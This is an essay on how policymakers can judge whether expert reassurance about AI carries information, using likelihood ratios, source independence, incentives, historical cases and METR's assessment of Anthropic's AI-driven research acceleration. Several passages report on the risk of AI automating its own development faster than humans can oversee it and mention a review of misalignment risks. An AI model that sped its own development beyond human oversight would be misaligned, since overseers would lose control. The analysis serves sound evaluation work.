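# How policymakers can judge whether expert reassurance about AI carries information

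## When does expert reassurance count as evidence?

Governments rely on experts to judge dangers that officials cannot assess themselves, now including those from artificial intelligence. They hear from computer scientists, company staff, security agencies and professional forecasters, who often disagree. Much of what they hear is reassurance, meaning an expert's statement that a danger is absent, small, distant or under control. In September 2026, for instance, ABC7 Chicago reported that computer scientists at the University of Chicago and Northwestern University thought fears of an imminent threat to humanity were largely exaggerated (*Chicago AI experts say concerns about humanity's demise are overblown*, 2026). An official who reads this has to decide how far to lower their estimate of the risk, which depends on whether the experts would have spoken differently if the danger were real.

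The American writer Scott Alexander described the problem in a 2022 essay of short fables, *Heuristics That Almost Always Work*. In the fable closest to government, a queen rules an island with a volcano that has a one-in-a-thousand chance of erupting in any year and gives only faint warning signs. She appoints a society of volcanologists. Some study the lava and occasionally report that it looks odd. Others secretly consult a rock inscribed "THE VOLCANO IS NOT ERUPTING" and tell her not to worry. As the years pass without an eruption, the queen punishes those who raised false alarms and promotes the confident ones, until after five centuries only the followers of the rock remain. They are still reassuring her when the volcano erupts and kills everyone.

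At those odds, the chance of five hundred years in a row without an eruption is about 61%, so the followers of the rock would probably have a perfect record without ever looking at the volcano. Their answer is a reflexive default, one that a person gives whatever the evidence. "This technology won't change everything" is a common example. A default can also be alarming, as when a commentator greets every new AI model as the beginning of the end. Reassuring defaults tend to be right because the base rate (how often this kind of event happens, before considering the particulars of the case) is low.

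### A worked example

The tool for separating the volcanologist from the rock is the likelihood ratio. It is the probability that an expert would make a given statement if the danger is real, divided by the probability that the expert would make it if the danger is not. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence, then gives the new odds:

odds of danger after the statement = odds of danger before it × likelihood ratio

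A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. Reassurance lowers the odds only if its ratio is below 1, and alarm raises them only if its ratio is above 1. Intelligence analysts use a less formal version of this idea. Richards Heuer, whose work the CIA used to train analysts, advised them in *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* (1999) to list the rival hypotheses across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, and to ask how "diagnostic" each piece of evidence is. Evidence that fits every hypothesis equally well doesn't help analysts choose between them.

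Suppose the chance of some danger is 2%, so that among 1,000 comparable cases, 20 are dangerous and 980 are safe. Three experts respond to these cases differently.

| Expert | Reassures if the danger is real | Reassures if it is not | Likelihood ratio of reassurance | Chance of danger after reassurance | Chance of danger after alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always reassures | 100% | 100% | 1 | 2% | (never raises one) |
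| Nearly always reassures | 80% | 98% | 0.82 | 1.6% | 17% |
| Tells cases apart | 10% | 90% | 0.11 | 0.23% | 15.5% |

The figures in the bottom row come from counting cases. The expert who tells cases apart reassures in 2 of the 20 dangerous cases and 882 of the 980 safe ones, so when an official hears reassurance from this expert, the chance of danger is 2 in 884, or about 0.23%. The same expert raises the alarm in 18 dangerous cases and 98 safe ones, so the chance of danger after an alarm is 18 in 116, or about 15.5%. Most of the alarms are false, but an alarm still raises the chance of danger almost eightfold from the initial 2%.

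If the queen ranked the three experts by how often they were right, she would get the order backwards. The expert who always reassures is right in 980 cases out of 1,000, the one who nearly always does in about 964, and the one who tells dangerous cases from safe ones in only 900. The expert who nearly always reassures is the most familiar of the three. This expert's reassurance is nearly worthless, because it also comes in 16 of the 20 dangerous cases, but their warning deserves at least as much attention as one from the expert who can tell the cases apart.

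Nobody can look up these percentages for a real adviser on AI. The first, the chance that the adviser would have been reassuring even if the danger were real, is the hard one to estimate, and officials seldom ask about it. They can't infer it from the adviser's confidence, seniority or fluency.

### Experts who share a source

Officials usually hear from more than one expert, and how much the combined reassurance counts as evidence depends on whether the experts reached their views independently. If three experts of the last kind in the table did, each multiplies the odds of danger by one ninth, and together they lower the chance of danger from 2% to about 0.003%. If two of them are repeating the third, the chance falls only to 0.23%, which is roughly eighty times higher, even though the official hears the same words in both cases.

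The philosopher Alvin Goldman, in *Experts* (2001), gave the general proof. Take two experts, A and B, who both reassure. Their joint likelihood ratio is A's own ratio multiplied by a second one:

P(B reassures, given that A does and the danger is real) ÷ P(B reassures, given that A does and the danger is not real)

If B blindly follows A, both probabilities are 1, so the second ratio is 1 and B's agreement adds no evidence. The ratio is also 1 if B agrees with A only 80% of the time, or 40%, as long as B is just as likely to agree when A is wrong as when A is right. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". The number of experts who agree therefore settles little by itself. A small group of reliable experts who work separately can provide stronger evidence than a large group that takes its opinions from a few leaders.

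Agreement regains some of its value if B could have caught A's mistake. Goldman describes two ways this can happen. B may have reached the view by a separate route, such as a different experiment, or may have looked for objections to A's reasons that A had not considered and found that they failed. Suppose that B would notice half the time when A wrongly reassures, and would agree 90% of the time when A rightly reassures. B's agreement then lowers the chance of danger from 0.23% to about 0.13%. Agreement from a fully independent second expert would have lowered it to about 0.025%. Most panels of advisers probably fall somewhere in that range because, as Goldman points out, people in the same field commonly pick up views from the same third parties.

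People seem to be poor at discounting repeated claims that come from a single source. Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019), in *The Illusion of Consensus*, had 240 American adults read invented news articles about Japan's economy. One group read four optimistic articles that cited four different experts, and another read four that all cited the same expert. Both groups also read one pessimistic article. A third group read one article on each side. Compared with the third group, confidence in the optimistic view was 15 points higher on a 100-point scale in the group that read four experts, and 13 points higher in the group that read one expert cited four times. Most participants could identify the cited experts afterwards, so inattention does not explain the result.

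Later results are mixed. FORRT's atlas of replication studies lists one attempt to repeat the experiment in *The Illusion of Consensus* and records it as a failure. Alister and colleagues (2025), in *How Convincing Is a Crowd?*, showed 78 American adults posts about 60 real-world claims and again found most of them insensitive to whether a consensus was independent, though some did give independent agreement more weight. Connor Desai, Ransom and colleagues (2025), in *Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus*, increased the number of repetitions. Their participants read up to ten social media posts for or against genetically modified crops, citing either ten experts or one expert ten times. Confidence rose about equally in both groups over the first few posts, then levelled off for the single expert and kept rising for the ten. So people can notice repetition, but apparently only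 after more of it than a minister is likely to encounter in a week of briefings. None of these experiments tested officials, who may be more careful or may have less time.

A recent case shows how hard it can be to count reassurances. On December 2, 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA) warned that AI companies had made discoveries affecting the security of encryption now in use. The same day, the NSA, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the White House cyber office said there was no "immediate and widespread threat" (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, *The world is not ending*, 2026). On December 3, Ollie Whitehouse, the technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said there was no immediate threat. The British prime minister's office agreed with the NSA that the danger was not imminent (The News International, *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat*, 2026). Two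 days later, Anthropic and OpenAI, the companies behind the discoveries, gave the public the same message in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026).

That makes seven bodies, but certainly not seven separate assessments. The companies had consulted the US government closely on what to disclose and when. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Whitehouse's agency had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. Whitehouse did call the discovery "valid", which suggests that his staff had examined it and could perhaps have dissented, and this is Goldman's second route to partial independence. The agreement is stronger evidence that such weaknesses exist, because researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses separately. On how soon anyone could exploit them, a reader outside government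 should count the seven bodies as closer to one source than seven, though their shared view may well be correct.

### When the default is right

A default can be true, and an official may do well to follow it. If 98% of scares of a certain kind come to nothing, the official should start by giving a new one a 2% chance of being real, and a vivid anecdote should not change that estimate. But the estimate already takes the default into account, so it is a mistake to lower it again when an expert who has consulted nothing else repeats the default. In Alexander's illustration, someone starts out 99.9% sure that a thing will not happen, hears experts claim further evidence against it, and ends up 99.999% sure, which cuts the odds of it happening a hundredfold. If the experts were only applying the rule that the listener already knew, the listener should have stayed at 99.9%.

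In *Rock is Strong*, a reply to Alexander, Zvi Mowshowitz accepts the danger of false confidence but thinks the fables make defaults look too easy. Anyone can repeat that the volcano is quiet, but "nothing ever changes" is much harder to turn into forecasts. Mowshowitz asks what odds it would have implied, a few years earlier, for dictatorship in Hungary or for cryptocurrency growing as large as it did. Applying a default requires deciding which class of events a new case belongs to, and an expert who repeats the default has at least done that. He therefore thinks an expert's agreement should hardly move anyone when the default is right 99.9% of the time, but should count for a substantial amount when it is right 90% of the time, because it then confirms that the listener has picked the right class.

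Alexander and Mowshowitz disagree less than they seem to. An expert who would speak up on seeing that a case was unusual is not a rock, so their reassurance has a likelihood ratio below 1. Reassurance from the expert in the middle row of the table, who misses most dangers but catches the glaring ones, lowers a 10% chance of danger to about 8.3%, and a 0.1% chance to about 0.08%. The proportional change is similar, but only the first is likely to matter to a decision. The remaining disagreement is about a factual question, how many experts check for exceptions before they reassure. Checking matters more than usual for AI because people disagree about which reference class AI belongs to. "Inventions that enthusiasts said would change everything" gives a comforting base rate, but an expert who assumes that AI belongs in that class has skipped the hard part, which is examining whether it does.

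Mowshowitz argues that unsolicited reassurance can make a danger seem more likely. If the default already makes a danger 99.9% unlikely and an expert volunteers that it is not happening, the listener might reasonably become more worried, since the expert saw a need to say so. The likelihood ratio therefore has to account for the expert's decision to speak as well as the words. During the encryption scare, a US official told Caputo and colleagues, "Bank accounts are not being drained. People don't need to hoard food." This would have been alarming in an ordinary week, but it added little worry because the public was already alarmed and cryptocurrency prices had already fallen.

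He also lays much of the blame on the queen, who rewarded advisers for comforting her. His remedies for her bear directly on the numbers in the table. She could set up three departments that do not talk to each other, which would make their agreement informative. She could also have someone leave strange-smelling material beside the volcano and see who reports it. That would measure the share of advisers who keep reassuring her when the signs of danger are present, which is the number she most lacks.

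### Reassurance about what?

A likelihood ratio applies to a particular claim, and "there is no need to worry" can mean at least four different things. The expert may mean that AI systems cannot do the dangerous thing (capability), that they will not be able to do it soon (timing), that the damage would be limited if they did (harm), or that existing defences would hold (safeguards). Each claim needs its own evidence, because strong evidence for one may have no bearing on the others.

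Whitehouse's briefing on encryption, as Martin reports it, kept claims about capability, timing, harm and safeguards unusually distinct. He offered no reassurance about capability, saying the discovery was new, valid and relevant to algorithms in use. He said there was no immediate threat. He did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery, and said the public should not worry about their bank accounts. He also said that post-quantum encryption, a newer kind designed to withstand quantum computers, already protects about 70% of British internet traffic. An official could accept the traffic figure, which is a measurement, but doubt the forecast about criminals, which is a judgment about what other people know and can do. The official would still not know what the other 30% of traffic contains.

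Sorting the claims also removes an apparent contradiction. As a statement about timing, "no immediate threat" is reasonably consistent with what happened the same week. The NSA urged the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to the new encryption, and Anthropic and OpenAI brought their own moves forward from several years away to the first half of 2027. These steps would have baffled anyone who took the statement to mean "no serious threat".

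Expert reassurance about one AI risk is often mistaken for reassurance about others. In September 2026, several Anthropic employees said publicly that the kind of AI they were building could kill billions of people within a few years. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, the computer scientist Cal Newport (2026) answered that the companies have no idea how to build superintelligence, that it may be impossible, and that enlarging today's language models will not be enough. If these claims about capability and timing are right, that particular catastrophe is less likely. They do not bear on what less capable systems might do, as Newport acknowledges in his title. The mistake comes later, when someone cites "superintelligence is a fairy tale" as a reason to leave existing systems alone. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the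 AI industry, is similarly specific in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026). He dismisses human extinction by 2030 and says in the same piece that AI is already doing harm.

Another weakness of evidence about timing is that it stops being reassuring once the capability arrives. Suppose an official estimates a 20% chance that a dangerous capability will arrive within five years and a 10% chance that it will cause serious harm if it does, for an overall risk of 2%. If an expert persuades her to lower the first estimate to 5%, the overall risk falls to 0.5%, and she may reasonably turn to other business. But she has no new reason to think the capability would be less harmful, so if it does arrive, she will face a 10% risk of serious harm.

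The same reasoning applies to alarm. An expert who warns of disaster whatever the evidence has a likelihood ratio of 1, so the warning leaves the chance of danger at 2%. Counting repeated opinions as independent misleads even more here than it does with reassurance. Three independent alarms from the best expert in the table would raise the chance of danger from 2% to about 94%, but three that repeat a single source would raise it only to 15.5%. The Anthropic employees who spoke out in September worked at one company, where they could see much of the same evidence and hear one another's arguments, so their number is a weak guide to how much evidence they add. Jacob Coxon, a former employee of OpenAI and Anthropic, told the broadcaster Anderson Cooper that humanity might not be here in five years. Marcus grants that about three years inside the two companies equip Coxon to report what people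 there believe, but holds that other parts of his warning are speculation or lie outside his expertise. An insider may know a good deal about what unreleased models can do but no more than anyone else about whether the world's defences would hold against them.

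## Why might an expert reassure without looking?

Even careful, honest advisers may give the same comforting answer whatever the evidence, because employers, colleagues and audiences can push them towards it without meaning to. Economists have worked out several ways this can happen. Official reassurance went badly wrong for related reasons in Britain in the 1990s and in Italy in 2009.

### How employers lose their careful experts

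The queen with the volcano lost her best advisers by punishing false alarms, but she would have lost most of them even if she had punished missed dangers equally. Suppose a ministry hires 100 experts of each type in the earlier table: those who always reassure, those who nearly always do, and those who can tell dangerous cases from safe ones. Each expert handles a separate series of cases, 2% of them dangerous, and the ministry dismisses anyone who raises a false alarm or misses a danger. After ten cases, about 82 of the experts who always reassure still have their jobs, compared with 70 of those who nearly always do and 35 of those who can tell the cases apart. After thirty cases, the numbers are 55, 34 and 4. The ministry loses almost all the experts who can tell the cases apart because 98% of cases are safe, and only someone who sometimes raises the alarm can get a safe case wrong.

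Weighing mistakes by the harm they do would help. Over 1,000 cases, the expert who tells dangerous cases from safe ones misses 18 fewer dangers than the one who always reassures, and raises 98 more false alarms. The first expert's mistakes do less harm overall if a missed danger is more than about five and a half times as harmful as a false alarm, as it surely would be for a volcano. But few employers can weigh mistakes this way, because a false alarm embarrasses people within months, while the disaster that would expose an empty reassurance may not come in the course of a career. People who predicted an AI catastrophe by a date now past were wrong and those who dismissed the prediction were right, whether or not they had examined the evidence.

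Selection can also favour alarm. A campaign group or news programme may keep inviting back experts whose warnings drew an audience, and lose interest in those who usually report that little is wrong.

### Why a good adviser may follow the first one

An expert who keeps the job may still stay quiet about a danger. David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein, in *Herd Behavior and Investment* (1990), explained why with a model of business managers who care about looking competent. The reasoning carries over to advisers. Suppose half of all advisers are skilled and half are guessing, and nobody knows which are which, including the advisers. The skilled ones read the evidence correctly 80% of the time, and because they are all reading the same evidence, they are right or wrong together. The guessers are right half the time, each separately. Two advisers speak in turn about a danger that is as likely to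 be real as not, and later everyone learns the truth. If listeners assumed that both had spoken sincerely, this is the chance they would then give that the second adviser is skilled:

| The second adviser | Turns out right | Turns out wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the first | 65% | 46% |
| Disagreed with the first | 53% | 13% |

Being wrong in company looks like bad luck, since skilled people make the same mistakes. Being wrong alone looks like incompetence.

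Now suppose the first adviser has reassured the minister and the second privately sees signs of danger. Their readings are equally good, so the second adviser thinks each is equally likely to be right. Dissent would lead on average to a reputation of 33%, halfway between 53% and 13%, while agreement would lead to about 56%, so the second adviser agrees. Listeners who realise this will stop giving credit for agreement, which lowers the 56% to the starting 50%. That is still better than the 33% the adviser could expect from dissent if listeners would take it as sincere. The second adviser therefore repeats the reassurance whatever the evidence shows, and becomes one of Goldman's non-discriminating reflectors without being foolish or corrupt.

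The first speaker could just as easily have raised an alarm, and the second would have echoed it, so the advice depends on who speaks first. This echoing also depends on skilled advisers tending to make the same mistakes and on advisers caring mainly about their reputations. It weakens if advisers gain when the minister decides correctly, or if their mistakes are independent, because being wrong together is then no more excusable than being wrong alone.

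### When the adviser wants something

Companies, campaigners and ministries usually have a stake in the decision, unlike advisers who want only to look competent. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel studied what a listener can learn from a party with a stake through what economists call cheap talk, where the party can say anything without penalty and nobody can check its claims.

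Suppose a company knows how dangerous its product is on a scale from 0 to 100, where every level is equally likely. An official wants to set precautions at the level of the danger, and the company wants them 10 points lower. If the official believed whatever number the company reported, the company would report 50 when the danger was 60. The official would learn to add 10, the company would report even lower numbers, and exact figures would soon carry no information.

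The company can still be truthful if it sends a cruder message, saying "low" when the danger is below 70 and "high" when it is above. The official responds to "low" with precautions of 35, the middle of the range from 0 to 70, and to "high" with 85. At a danger of exactly 70, the company wants precautions of 60, which is 25 points from either response, so it is indifferent between them. Below 70 it does better by saying "low", and above 70 by saying "high", so it has no reason to lie.

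The further apart the two sides' wishes are, the fewer grades of danger the company can credibly convey. If *b* is the gap as a share of the whole scale, the maximum number of grades is the largest whole number *N* for which 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* is less than 1. On a 100-point scale, a gap of 2 points allows five grades, 5 points allow three, and 10 points allow two. At 25 points or more, nothing the company says carries any information.

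In the example, "high" is more informative than "low" because it places the danger in the top 30 points, while "low" covers everything from 0 to 70. If the speaker is instead a campaign group that wants precautions 10 points stricter than the official does, the dividing line moves to 30. Its warnings then cover everything from 30 to 100, and its reassurances are rarer and more precise. To use this, the official has to know which way the speaker leans and by roughly how much.

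### Beef and the 1989 working party

British vets identified bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), a fatal brain disease of cattle, in 1986. In February 1989 a government working party led by the zoologist Richard Southwood judged that the risk to people was remote. It relied heavily on a comparison with scrapie, a similar disease that sheep had carried for over two centuries without apparent harm to people. It added that the implications would be extremely serious if it was wrong. For the next seven years, ministers and officials told the public that beef was safe. The agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his four-year-old daughter a beefburger in front of the cameras in May 1990. In March 1996 the government announced that BSE had probably spread to humans.

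By the time Lord Phillips's public inquiry reported in 2000, more than 80 people were dead or thought to be dying. The inquiry concluded that the government had not lied. Ministers and officials believed the risk was remote and were preoccupied with preventing an alarmist overreaction, but the inquiry called their "campaign of reassurance" a mistake. They had cited the working party's provisional opinion as though it were settled science, even as new evidence, such as a cat that developed a similar disease in 1990, weakened the comparison with scrapie. The reassurance also helped to weaken the slaughterhouse precautions that were supposed to justify it. The inquiry found that the government had not told the people enforcing them about the possible risk to humans.

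The agriculture ministry's statements were poor evidence because most of them went back to one cautious judgment made in 1989. Someone who heard them again in 1993 learned almost nothing about what scientists had found since. A cynic in 1990 would have attributed the statements to the interests of farmers, because the ministry both sponsored farming and protected consumers. The inquiry rejected that explanation, finding that the ministry had no policy of favouring producers at consumers' expense.

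### L'Aquila: what the scientists said

An earthquake struck the Italian city of L'Aquila on April 6, 2009, and killed more than 300 people. Small tremors had shaken the area for months, and a local technician had alarmed residents with predictions of a large quake. On March 31, Italy's civil protection department brought leading seismologists and engineers to the city for a meeting. In a phone call the day before, which investigators recorded, department head Guido Bertolaso described the meeting as a media operation to calm the public.

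According to the minutes, the seismologist Enzo Boschi said that a large earthquake like the one of 1703 was unlikely in the short term but that nobody could rule it out. But Bernardo De Bernardinis, the department's deputy head, said in a television interview that the scientific community had told him there was no danger, because the tremors were releasing energy. He agreed with the reporter that people could relax with a glass of wine. Seismologists reject the idea that small tremors remove the danger, since they release too little energy to prevent a large earthquake.

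De Bernardinis gave the interview before the meeting began, so nothing the scientists said there could have influenced it. The interview was therefore no evidence of their assessment, but viewers had no way of knowing this.

In 2012 a court convicted De Bernardinis and six scientists and engineers of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. The charge concerned how they had assessed and communicated the risk, though many foreign commentators protested that Italy was punishing scientists for failing to predict an earthquake. An appeal court acquitted the six in 2014 and cut De Bernardinis's sentence to two years, and Italy's highest court upheld both decisions in 2015. An official who hears that "the scientists say it's fine" can avoid ending up in the viewers' position by asking to see what the scientists said and when they said it.

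### Who gains from which answer about AI?

People on every side of the argument about AI have interests, and most have reasons to lean either way.

| Who is speaking | Reasons to reassure | Reasons to raise the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Avoiding regulation, lawsuits and nervous customers | Making products look powerful; favouring rules that small rivals can't afford to meet |
| Investors | Protecting the value of their holdings | Talking up how much the technology could change |
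| Rivals of the leading companies | Avoiding rules that would stop them catching up | Slowing the leaders down |
| Safety organisations | Keeping their access to companies; looking moderate to officials | Attracting donations, attention and staff |
| Academics | Defending earlier views; keeping industry funding; not looking credulous | Winning grants, readers and influence |
| Governments | Preventing panic; attracting investment | Justifying new powers and larger security budgets |

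Some people belong in two rows. Matt Clifford chaired ARIA, a British public agency that funds research, much of it on AI, and had advised the prime minister on AI. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that he was joining the company. In a letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science committee of the British Parliament, described the new job as a global lobbying role and called the overlap a "clear conflict of interest". The science minister, McDonald (2026), replied that officials had learned of the plan on July 31 and had agreed safeguards in August. Clifford resigned on September 6, four days after the announcement, but stayed until November 6 under stricter terms. He was to withdraw from decisions that could disproportionately benefit Anthropic, and ARIA could agree no partnerships with the company and had to report to the ministry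 every fortnight.

These rules governed Clifford's decisions and the confidential information he held, as conflict-of-interest rules usually do. A listener can't use them to judge whether, or how far, a person's opinions have shifted. Timing is also a problem, because for a month officials knew of an interest that the public did not.

Independent evaluators also have ties to AI companies. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, which have given it access to their models and free credits to run them. METR has a reason to stay on good terms with these companies because they could withdraw their cooperation. It also has a reason not to reassure, because it exists to inform the public about AI's risks and would matter less if there were few.

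### Are company warnings a form of marketing?

Critics often say that AI companies warn about their products to advertise them, because a model that could be dangerous must be powerful, and powerful models attract customers and investors. In 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 over fears of misuse, which drew wide press coverage. It released the model nine months later, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Cheap talk theory supports some of this suspicion, since a company risks little by warning in general terms that AI may be dangerous.

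Defenders reply that the companies have also done things that cost them money. By the end of November 2026, Anthropic had paused the release of its next frontier model (a model at the leading edge of capability). The decision came up in *USA*, a written exchange in the British Parliament between Reed and Elmore (2026). While a model is unreleased, it earns nothing from customers, and rivals can win those customers.

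A sacrifice is good evidence that a company believes its own warning only if the company would not have made it otherwise. A company that pauses gives up little if the model was not ready anyway. It also gives up less than it appears to if staff keep using the model themselves. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that a model can be helping to build its successor long before the public hears of it. To judge how much a pause reveals about a company's beliefs, an official needs to know what work stopped. Calls for regulation need similar care. Anthropic supports a legal speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves, and could lose a great deal if legislators agreed, but it gives up little by asking.

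Statements that hurt the speaker are more persuasive. Suppose a company that has had a serious safety lapse has a 30% chance of disclosing it, and a company that hasn't has a 1% chance of wrongly reporting one. An official who starts out thinking a lapse is 10% likely should raise that to 77% after an admission, but lower it only to about 7% if the company reports nothing. In August 2026, Anthropic revealed that filters meant to catch requests for help with biological weapons had not been running on its contractors' conversations, and it downgraded a verdict it had given in February (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). This admission is hard to explain as advertising, because it doesn't flatter the company the way a warning that its model is powerful might.

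Even an admission can serve the speaker, because it can make people more trusting about whatever remains hidden. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz welcomed Anthropic's August disclosures of alarming facts that it could have kept to itself, but only on the assumption that the company was not "silently omitting the worst of it."

Judging experts by their motives is difficult because a determined sceptic can say that a company reassures people to protect its sales, warns them to advertise its power and admits mistakes to win their trust. An explanation that fits every possible statement doesn't help anyone decide which statements to believe. Having a motive also doesn't make someone wrong. Company leaders have an obvious reason to exaggerate AI progress, but when the writer Benjamin Todd scored recent forecasts in October 2026, he found theirs only slightly too optimistic. A known interest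 is a reason to look for evidence that doesn't depend on the speaker's word, and in late 2026 METR had an unusual chance to do that.

### What Anthropic reported and what METR found

Anthropic publishes periodic reports on the risks from its own models. One risk is that AI could take over research and development, including the development of more powerful AI, faster than people can oversee it. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and agreed with the conclusion, but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that METR criticised for its sample size and framing, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only this evidence. Later evidence, including METR's own tests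 of the model, persuaded it. Anthropic's reassurance was correct, but the survey behind it was weak evidence of whether the danger was real.

In the public version of the next report, from August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) relayed this to investors, along with the company's acknowledgement that it had become less certain about the risks of autonomous AI.

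METR read the private version, which, according to Brinsa, gave Anthropic's central estimate as just under 2. The company thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated its own factor of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in that version. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

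The factor of 2 mattered because Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that to meet it, the company must observe or expect its models' capabilities to be improving twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and must find it plausible that AI is the cause. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, METR judged that the August report had understated the acceleration and that Anthropic had plausibly crossed its early warning threshold by then. However, METR agreed with the company's reassurance that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low.

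A reader of "not yet by a factor of 2" could not tell whether Anthropic meant 1.97 or 1.2. As with the working party on BSE, the most important caveat did not reach the public. The omission also counts against the marketing charge, at least on this point, because a company exaggerating its AI's power to attract customers would have made stronger claims in public than in private, and Anthropic was more restrained in public. Anthropic did have a reason to prefer a figure below its own warning threshold, but that alone doesn't show why it chose those words.

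METR based its judgment on far more than the August report. Its staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time, and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. They took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free tokens, which they used mostly to analyse data. They did not ask to try the unreleased models.

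Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The main public evidence is an index that combines scores from many tests and had been rising at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to the tests. METR attributed roughly 80% of the current acceleration to AI and stressed how uncertain this was.

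An official also needs to ask whether a speed-up refers to overall progress or to researchers' own work. In an informal poll, Anthropic's staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks this may be consistent with overall progress being "less than twice as fast". Progress comes from more computing power for training as well as better methods, so doubling the overall pace might require researchers to improve their methods two to three times as fast. They also need computing power for experiments. If that matters as much as their own labour, their labour has to speed up by roughly the square of the speed-up in methods, or four to nine times, and this speed-up must keep growing as the easy discoveries run out. A company could therefore be progressing less than twice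 as fast while its researchers already work several times faster than before.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so its finding was not a reflex. The article also criticises outsiders for being surprised. People inside the companies had been saying for some time that what they knew was alarming, and METR found that they had good reason to say so on this subject. On November 10, in an amended filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, rather than on its observations of current models.

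### What outsiders cannot check

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's findings, and METR had the right to say where this affected its conclusions. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR reported that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the details could help other developers go faster.

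Outsiders can examine the test scores and argue about the range from 1.1 to 2.9, but Cotra points out that they can't check why METR gave AI most of the credit, because Anthropic redacted the reasons. Mowshowitz adds that the company removed the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow the acceleration. Readers therefore can't judge what is causing the speed-up or whether it will continue, which are two of the questions that matter most for policy. They must instead trust METR's judgment, "much more than would be ideal" by its own account. Full publication might not settle these questions, because much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

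An unredacted review may be less informed than a redacted one. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published in October, gives METR's assessment of a different part of the August report. Anthropic had the power to block that review but removed nothing from it. However, the reviewers had seen only the company's internal report, while the November team saw much more but could publish less of what it saw.

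Anthropic's agreement with METR adds a little support, but it is not a second independent measurement because both organisations were interpreting the same internal data. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, told a committee of the British Parliament on December 4 that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions. White declined to give the committee the unredacted report and accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify.

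In a letter sent the same day, the committee's chair, Byrne (2026), argued that a commercial reason for keeping material from the public was no reason to keep it from a parliamentary committee, and that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies put competition ahead of public safety. He asked for a confidential copy by December 11. A copy would let the committee judge whether the hidden evidence supports METR's conclusions, but everyone else would have to take the committee's word for it.

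## What can a track record show?

Officials who can't inspect the evidence behind an expert's opinion can still check how the expert's earlier opinions turned out. Counting how often the expert was right can mislead them, because when disasters are rare, someone who always says there is no danger will almost always be right. Meteorologists met this problem with tornado forecasts in 1884, and the measures they developed in response work for experts on any subject.

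### Sergeant Finley's tornadoes

In the spring of 1884 John Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, began forecasting tornadoes. He divided the central and eastern United States into 18 districts and, usually twice a day, declared conditions in each one favourable or unfavourable for a tornado over the following hours. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, gives the results for the first three months:

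| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finley forecast a tornado | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| Finley forecast no tornado | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley's tornado forecasts were right 2,708 times out of 2,803, or 96.6%. Two months after he published, G. K. Gilbert pointed out that anyone who forecast "no tornado" every time would have been right 98.2% of the time without studying the weather. Finley had counted a correct "no tornado" forecast as much as a correct tornado warning, although the first is far easier to get right.

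Finley's forecasts were still informative. A tornado followed 28% of his warnings but only 0.9% of his all-clears, compared with 1.8% of all his forecasts. A warning multiplied the odds of a tornado by 21, and an all-clear cut them by a little more than half. He caught 28 tornadoes and raised 72 false alarms, so his warnings did more good than harm if missing a tornado is at least 2.6 times as bad as a false alarm.

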